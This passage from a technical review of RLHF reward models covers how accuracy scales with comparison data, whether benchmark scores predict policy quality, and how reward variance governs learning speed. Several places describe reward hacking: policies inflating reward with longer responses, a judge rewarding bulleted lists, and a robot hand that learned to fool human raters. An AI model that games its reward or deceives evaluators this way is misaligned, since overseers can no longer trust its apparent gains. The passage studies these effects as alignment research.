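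The rule is still loose as a practical setting. The constructive method's crossing point is at half the divergence, which for 1,000 comparisons is 3.8 nats, or about 120 candidates instead of 5,400. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either, and at $p = 0.001$ the crossing point for 1,000 comparisons drops to 1.1 nats. The theorem therefore supports claims about how the limit grows much better than claims about its value.

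A divergence limit in nats also does not carry over from one method to another. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, and it began to over-optimise at a higher divergence. A limit tuned on best-of-N would therefore stop PPO too early. How the developer enforces the limit seemed to matter less. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

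The bound also assumes that all comparisons are chosen in advance. It doesn't cover collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses during training, which can shift the whole curve.

### Runs from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the simulated-annotator design with current open models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama 3.3 family supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot comparison site, and the team paired off the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt.

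They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every dataset size, they ran best-of-N sampling at many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks for four candidate functions $f$ to see which described them best. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the share of variance explained was as follows:

| Formula | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
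|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The top two rows are much closer, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fits slightly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range because their curves, if matched at both ends, never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin, though the fit is a little worse for the 4-billion-parameter proxy, at 0.972. The distinction barely matters for planning a labelling budget, because under either formula each tenfold increase in data adds about as much as the last one, or slightly less.

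Replacing best-of-N with exponential tilting gave almost identical fits. Tilting reweights the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. It is an idealisation of reinforcement learning, and the team didn't train any policies.

The noisy runs used labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with the gold scores, so close pairs were often mislabelled, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold order. The curve was still logarithmic, with more scatter. But the fit has two free constants, so a lower curve can have the same shape, and a good fit to noisy data doesn't show that the noise did no harm. These errors are also the least harmful kind, because they fall mostly on pairs where the choice matters least.

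These runs support the shape that the theorem predicts, whereas Gao and colleagues had found no clean pattern. But the link between the theorem and the experiment is looser than the close fit suggests. The theorem assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, yet every test response in the experiment was outside it. The gains therefore came entirely from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory reduces to the single number $p$. The gold rewards also weren't quite normal, as they were skewed towards low scores in all four prompts that the team examined. The fits concern the height of the peak, so they don't test the companion rule about where to stop.

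As the datasets grew, the team kept 300 comparisons per prompt and 600 per update of the model's weights. The smallest dataset therefore contains two prompts and allows one update, while the largest contains 1,000 prompts and allows 500 updates. The four-pass test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone do little. But the variety of prompts rises with the number of comparisons, so the curve can't separate their effects.

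### Comparisons made by people

With human labels, researchers can usually measure only accuracy, and the pattern is similar. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the eightfold increase added a little over three points. Doubling the model's size added 1.8 points.

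Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to comparisons that crowdworkers made while chatting with Anthropic's early models. For a reward model with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons about helpfulness,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

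If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy, close to the gain for summaries. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% by labelling alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or nearly 17 million. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and disagreement between labellers would probably stop accuracy from rising before it reached 80%.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker than it looks, because Bai and colleagues found no simple trend when they trained on the summary comparisons. Performance changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

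Later work found that the benefit of more comparisons depends heavily on the dataset and the test. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. Using more of a dataset often made no difference to the score on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models, and sometimes lowered it. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more data and more varied data improved reward models, but concluded that RLHF as a whole gains less from extra computation than pretraining does.

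For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered millions of public preference pairs. Adding 12 million of them unfiltered did not improve on the initial reward model. When people and language models first checked the pairs and removed or reversed the doubtful ones, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the checked mixture, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A logarithmic law describes the gain from adding more data of the same good quality, so it may not hold when a developer adds unchecked data.

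### Fifteen million forum votes

In the largest experiment of this kind, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on public forums instead of paid labellers, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They first tried 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On one broad benchmark, a model trained on StackExchange votes scored 76.7%, against 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. So they chose StackExchange, collected about 15 million pairs, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

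What more data achieved depended on the kind of test:

- On pairs designed to mislead, such as a polished answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On questions with a checkable answer, model size decided the matter. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest made no progress.
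- On tests of people's or language models' preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement for any of the models.

The last result is awkward because RLHF is now used mainly to teach preferences that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to style. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the pairs won by the shorter answer then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, while accuracy on the others held steady. The reward model was losing a crude bias toward longer answers. On a test whose labellers share that bias, the model's score would stay flat or fall.

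They checked this with best-of-N sampling, using reward models from different points in training to choose among 256 responses, and scored the chosen responses on two automatic benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to prefer concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to pick the better answer and tends to reward length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000. The useful amount of data for the same reward model therefore differed by a factor of more than 15 between the benchmarks. Style doesn't fully explain the results, because the team still saw no improvement with more data on the preference tests after statistically removing the effects of length and formatting. They leave the reason open.

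Forum votes did help as preparation for training on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model later trained on 7,000 such comparisons, starting from the vote-trained model raised the best-of-64 score on Arena-Hard from 65.9 to 70.3. With a different set of 800,000 comparisons, the score rose only from 72.4 to 74.6. Forum votes can therefore replace some purpose-made comparisons, mostly when purpose-made ones are scarce.

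### What a simulated annotator leaves out

With a gold model, the truth is whatever the gold model outputs, so every further label brings the proxy closer to the truth, at least on average when the labels are noisy. Human labels, however, can be consistently wrong. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball, because the people judging it couldn't tell the difference. More comparisons from the same people would have reinforced this behaviour. The gold-model setup doesn't include this kind of error, so it probably overstates how much more data helps when labellers are easiest to fool.

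The proxy and the gold model are also both language models trained on similar text, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated. A large network's judgments may be easier for a small network to imitate than a person's, in which case the simulated learning curves would be too steep.

Using just one annotator also matters. Noise drawn from the Bradley–Terry model averages out because a single reward function underlies all the labels. If one person prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, no single function underlies their labels, and collecting more only gives a more precise estimate of the mix of preferences. The two judges in the *WorldPM* experiment differed in roughly this way, and how much data was enough depended on which judge was used.

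Researchers can measure part of the gap between a gold model and the people it replaces. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes and used it as the gold standard for creative writing. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so a proxy that copied it perfectly would score perfectly in the simulation but still disagree with readers' votes on about one pair in five. The 79% also applies only to stories written by people, while the policies under test wrote their own. Raychev and colleagues therefore present their rankings of policies as relative to this judge. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

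## Benchmark accuracy and policy quality across many reward models

A developer with several reward models must choose one before running RLHF. The most reliable way to compare them is to train a policy with each, but that is expensive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the results also depend on the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and the training settings. So developers usually score the reward models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test responses, and choose one that scores well.

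Several teams have measured the benchmark accuracy of many reward models, used the same models for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and correlated accuracy with the quality of the results. Accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. For reinforcement learning, a very low score reliably predicts a poor policy, but among reasonably good reward models, a higher score is a poor guide to which one will train the better policy unless the benchmark closely matches the task.

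### Building a benchmark

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, consists of response pairs in which one response is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Good reward models now score above 90% on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Unpublished prompts matter because a benchmark that reuses prompts from the tests later given to the policy could correlate with those tests merely because they share questions.

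Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A reward model that scored the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would pick the correct response 73% of the time. This partly explains why leading models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original.

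The hard part is finding wrong responses that are wrong in a known way:

- For factual questions, the team mixed natural mistakes with errors that a model had inserted on request. They kept an item only if two language models agreed on which response was accurate, which removed about 30%.
- For instruction following, they added a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" and checked it with a program. All four responses came from the same model, so that general quality wouldn't give the answer away.
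- For relevance, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.
- A last group has many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). A good reward model scores all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one.

### Strong prediction for best-of-N

Malik and colleagues collected 113 reward models, including many they had trained themselves. They used the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. Each reward model picked one response per prompt. Across the reward models, the average test score of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

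A high figure is expected, since picking the best of 16 responses is nearly the same task as picking the best of four. But the figure is also partly due to using Tulu to write the responses. When the team used stronger models, too many of the 16 responses were already correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The link between benchmark accuracy and policy quality is therefore likely to be weaker for a developer who starts from a strong model. Many of the 113 reward models also share a base model and training data, so they amount to fewer than 113 independent cases.

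### Weak prediction for reinforcement learning

The team then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO, all starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
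| 9 built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark accuracy and policy quality after PPO. Without the three reward models in the first row, which the team made bad on purpose, the correlation is −0.72. Removing them lowers the best-of-16 correlation from 0.92 to 0.66, so the benchmark keeps most of its predictive value for best-of-16.

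In the second row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and the policies by only 1.2. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest in its group. Once a reward model is decent, something else seems to limit the policy, perhaps the prompts or the size of the model being trained.

### Shared lineage

The surprising result is in the last row of the table. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model, but different teams did the later training. Two of the 17 reward models, one built on each, can be compared almost directly because they were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it reached 60.4. The one built on Llama Instruct scored higher, at 72.9, but its policy reached only 54.5, barely above where it started.

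Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They repeated the Llama runs with a lighter KL penalty, and the gap remained. They also scored the 17 reward models on four other test sets. Scores on all five sets correlated with one another at 0.89 or higher, so a developer relying on a different general benchmark would have made much the same mistake. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

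It is unclear why lineage matters. In the best-of-16 column, the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among responses from the Tulu model before PPO, so the problem arose after training had begun to change the responses. The team also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model. But all the responses in a PPO run come from one policy, so a uniform bias of this kind would largely cancel out.

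### Tests that resemble the task

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found a much stronger link between benchmark accuracy and policy quality with reinforcement learning. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about the common knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. Each prompt comes with a correct response that uses the right cultural reference and wrong responses that use mismatched ones.

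The team trained 17 policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, each with a different reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that makes a response more probable if it scores above the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They then tested the policies on cultural knowledge and conversation. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in the policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77). Their scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of *RewardBench* into many languages, explained less than 10%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

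Both figures come from the same reward models and the same policies, so differences in size, data or base model can't easily explain why one benchmark predicted the policies' results and the other didn't. The obvious remaining explanation is the benchmarks' content. However, GPT-4o translated many of CARB's prompts and also graded two of the three tests of the policies, so its biases may have raised the correlation by affecting both sets of scores.

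Even a benchmark that closely matches the task may not predict policy quality well. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets the needs of a particular user. They trained a small policy, with half a billion parameters, against each of six reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Older tests of personalisation did worse, and Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six reward models a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. They point out that each accuracy figure rests on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. This makes the individual scores precise, but the correlation still rests on only six reward models.

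### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Most of these studies grade the policy automatically, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. Nine popular reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The team paired the top response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more probable relative to the rejected ones without any further scoring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three unmodified models.

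The best predictor of those votes was accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site, with a correlation of 0.77. More complex measures, such as whether the reward model ranked 20 chatbots in the same order as people did, had almost no predictive value. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to overstate its correlation. The policies were also close in quality. On the site's rating scale, the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time, and four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from, within the margin of error.

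Using a reward model's score on its weaker prompt categories, instead of its average, raised the correlation to 0.80. With nine cases, that difference is too small to be strong evidence, but the reasoning is sound because a policy in training can exploit whichever area the reward model judges worst. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites later evidence for the same idea and suggests leaderboards designed to expose reward models' failings.

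Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the votes, probably in part because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that scored high on its leaderboard. Among models selected this way, the remaining differences in score come more from luck and from tuning for the test. Malik and colleagues saw a hint of such tuning when scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves.

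DPO also makes this an easier case than PPO. The reward model scores only responses from the starting model, so the policy cannot find new responses that the reward model overrates.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write a short rationale and then name the better response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these rationales to examine the reasons for a model's choices, which accuracy doesn't measure. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies to an upset user but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with that reward model may learn to write bulleted lists.

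To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each test pair and then check whether the judge's rationale named the same decisive points. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the judge gets both the label and the reasons right. Two open judges show the difference on one of the three benchmarks, HelpSteer3:

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74.7% | 74.1% |
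| Correct labels with unsound reasons, as a share of correct labels | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Fidelity score | 30.6% | 44.5% |
| Policy trained with the judge | collapsed | kept improving |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so neither the benchmark accuracy nor the training curve gave any warning.

Across the roughly seven judges that Lai and colleagues used for RLHF, label accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The low figures for label accuracy seem to come mostly from one collapsed run, which used RRM-32B as the judge. Among the six other judges with published policy scores, label accuracy correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 and the fidelity score at 0.81 to 0.92. Checking the judges' reasons therefore still helps predict policy quality, but the gap is smaller without RRM-32B.

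The fidelity score also depends on how Gemini 3 Pro judges reasons, because it writes the references and does the checking. As one would expect, Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks. A pair can also have more than one valid justification, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, compares reward models built from four sizes of Qwen2.5 and trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Scores on the original *RewardBench* rose with size, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters through 93.2% and 93.6% to 95.2% at 72 billion. The largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest.

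They then ran the same RLHF recipe on a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models from across this range. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best Arena-Hard results after a statistical correction for length and formatting, and scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition test than the policy trained with the smallest. Coding scores hardly changed. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer responses, and much of its apparent gain on Arena-Hard disappeared after the correction. Response length stayed far more stable with the largest reward model.

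Training a policy with the small reward model was also unstable. In the basic setup, the best policy came at step 350, before the run collapsed. Changing how the loss was averaged and compressing the rewards into a fixed range moved the best policy to step 950. But the compression raised the raw Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 and lowered the corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the policy seems to have learned mainly style in the extra steps. The 72-billion-parameter reward model needed neither change.

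Accuracy and policy quality rise together here, but so does model size, so the comparison can't show that accuracy was the cause. Wang, Lee and colleagues think resistance to exploitation matters more once scores pass 90%. In their experience, a low *RewardBench* score usually meant a poor policy, but the highest-scoring reward model didn't reliably produce the best policy. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could make even a good RLHF run unstable, so the team reused prompts from the preference data.

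### Ten reward models that differ only in their labels

In most of these studies, the reward models differ in size, training data and base model as well as in accuracy, and any of these could affect the policy directly. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of flipped labels. They paired each gold model with the nine others, which gave 90 combinations, though these are far from independent.

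For each combination, the team divided the gold reward gained by optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself. This ratio correlated with the proxy's accuracy at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. So even with size, data and base model held fixed, accuracy left about 44% of the variance unexplained for best-of-N and 59% for PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which may have widened the gap.

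Part of the remainder comes from the choice of prompts and responses in the test. With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the result on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, matching the prompts gave no such advantage, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the responses to others.

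Drawing the test responses from the model about to be trained didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared one of the best responses with a middling one, because PPO moves the policy further, until most of its responses would have ranked near the top before training. A test set of typical responses contains few such pairs.

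## Experiments in which the more accurate reward model trained a worse policy

In a few experiments, the more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. This is stronger evidence against the idea that accuracy is the limit than a weak correlation would be, because noise alone could produce a weak correlation. One of these studies also includes a mathematical explanation, though it is more about how fast a policy learns than how good it eventually becomes.

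### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave this result its name. The team trained T5 models of three sizes, all under a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. For each quality, the team saved one reward model at many points in its training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They trained policies against these saved versions with PPO, stopped any run in which the policy moved too far from the reference policy, and graded the results with three other reward models. For each quality and each size of policy, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best results.

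The experiment's design is too weak to support firm conclusions. The graders were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, within about a percentage point of the best reward models tested, so they could easily have missed a real improvement. The team also lists only one random seed. If 20 reward models differed only by luck, the most accurate one would train the best policy one time in 20, and we'd expect the winner to have moderate accuracy. Accuracy also isn't a very good scale here. A factuality model was already 64% accurate after two training steps, probably because about 64% of the examples have the same label.

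Chen and colleagues suspected overfitting, but they also noticed that the best reward models often gave more varied rewards. With the smallest policy, this held for relevance and completeness but not for factuality. They measured the variation over a whole training run, so it reflects both differences between responses and changes in the policy.

### Reward variance and the slope of the objective

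Variation between responses to the same prompt is what matters in the theory of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. For a policy $\pi$ and one prompt, let $V$ be the average reward of the policy's responses. The reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)^2\big].$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn independently from the policy. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the gaps between scores and not on whether their order is right. It also depends on the policy, since a response that the policy almost never produces hardly affects it.

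PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods, which means that they follow the slope of the average reward as the policy's parameters change. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for each response. Each response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, and the slope with respect to its logit is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

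If every likely response scores close to the average, the second factor is close to zero for all of them. An unlikely response may score far from the average, but then the first factor is close to zero. Squaring and adding up, and using the fact that a probability is never smaller than its own square, gives

$$\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}.$$

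So the slope can't be steeper than the standard deviation of the reward. In a real language model the responses share parameters, but the slope still shrinks as the reward's variance shrinks.

Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so a slope that starts gentle can't steepen quickly. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound covers the gold reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much on either.

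*MMR1* (2025) has a theorem in the other direction, which guarantees a minimum expected improvement proportional to a prompt's reward variance. It therefore favours high-variance prompts.

### Three responses, three reward models

Suppose that, for the user who is panicking about a presentation, the policy writes the warm response and the blunt one about equally often, and something off-topic once in 10,000 tries. From best to worst, the true order is warm, blunt, off-topic. The table compares training with three reward models and no KL penalty. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, assuming very small updates.

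| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the warm response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the blunt response | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Score of the off-topic response | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the three pairs | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| Time until the warm response reaches 90% | 6.6 | 66 | 3.3 |

Models A and B order the responses identically, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But nearly all of B's range separates the two likely responses from one that almost never comes up. At the start, the slope for the warm response's logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ with A and $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ with B. B's gap between the two likely responses remains a tenth of A's, so training takes ten times as long. Model C wrongly ranks the off-topic response above the blunt one, yet training with it is still twice as fast as with A.

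Without a penalty, all three models eventually lead to a policy that always writes the warm response. With a KL penalty, the final policies also differ, because the optimal odds grow exponentially with the gap in score. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of warm over blunt become about 22,000 to 1 with A but only 2.7 to 1 with B, so B's policy stops at 73% warm responses however long it trains. A developer could fix this by lowering $\beta$ to 0.01, but only if the gaps are equally narrow on every prompt. Otherwise the penalty becomes too weak on prompts with wider gaps.

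### A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for policies with a separate logit for each response. For any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. Training with an almost completely inaccurate one can produce the same gain in a time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the starting policy assigns to some response that is good enough.

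The slow model gives nearly equal scores to every likely response, in the right order. The fast one gives its top score to the one good response and gets the order of all the others wrong. The example depends on the fast model being right about the one response that training will make common. The same construction works for almost any pair of accuracies, so some reward models are fast and others are slow at nearly every level of accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that high accuracy is a handicap.

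A further theorem is that two reward models can each train one starting policy quickly and another very slowly, depending on which good responses the policy already writes. Therefore, no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, even if the test pairs and labels are perfect.

### Tests of the theory on small policies

To test this, the team used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, as the policy and an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons used the policy's own responses for some of the prompts and responses from the dataset for the rest. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the responses to each prompt in perfect order but removes most of the spread in their scores on that half. The team put all the scores on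 a common scale before measuring variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
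| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, three times with each reward model. Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Early in training, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

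Across the six proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early rise in the proxy reward and 0.83 with the early rise in the gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the gold reward. A plain average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in the gold reward, at 0.94.

These correlations depend heavily on the squeezed model. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fall in the same order, so those five alone can't separate their effects. The squeezed model is also an extreme case, because on half of the prompts it shrinks a gap of one point to 0.001. With the team's KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy would change the odds between two such responses by roughly 2%, so even unlimited training would have gained almost nothing on those prompts.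 The team reports the same trends with other squeezing factors, shares of prompts and KL coefficients. The early lead over the gold reward is better evidence, because the team altered neither reward model.

Reward variance also predicted the rise in the gold reward less well when the team changed the policy, its earlier training, the gold reward or the method of scaling. The correlation was then between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance still predicted the rise in the proxy reward fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.94. This is roughly what the theory implies, since variance determines how fast the policy can increase the proxy reward, while accuracy determines how much of that increase carries over to the gold reward.

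The team also tried four public reward models on six policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. It always produced the largest rise in its own score but never the largest rise in the gold reward. For four of the six policies, the best result came from a reward model that was the most accurate, or tied for the most accurate, on that policy's responses. Accuracy on a policy's own responses was a fairly good guide to which of these ordinary reward models would work best, though some of the margins are tiny.

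### Attempts to raise the variance

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated slope. Training estimates this slope from a few sampled responses, so when the true slope is nearly zero, the estimate is mostly noise. In preliminary runs, Razin and colleagues found that scaling didn't change the trends. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the reward model to leave wider margins between good and bad responses.

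*ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to rewards that take only a few distinct values, and reports faster learning and better models. It cites the variance theorem as the reason, but that explanation seems doubtful. Fresh noise with an average of zero leaves each response's expected reward unchanged, so the true slope stays just as flat. If the noise helps, it probably does so in another way, such as by encouraging exploration.

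### Stalling on mediocre responses

Two reward models with the same variance can still train a policy towards different responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examines which responses gain probability. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 20% and scores 0.5 above the average, while an excellent one has a probability of 1% and scores 1 above it. The slopes for their logits (probability times score above the average) are 0.1 and 0.01, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response first. Once it writes little else, its rewards hardly vary and learning nearly stops.

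They prove that this delay can be longer than any given time if the best response is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score avoids the delay, so the error speeds up learning. The proof assumes that raising one response's probability doesn't directly help similar responses. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, moving towards one may help the policy reach the other.

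The effect also appears in a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to satisfy two writing constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both led it to learn both. They also found cases where half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed, so the theory shows that partial credit can hurt, but not that it always does.

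They tried to use the theory to build a better test, with limited success. The test is a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong order as an error if the worse responses all score below the policy's current average, because those responses won't gain probability. With 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation was still below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

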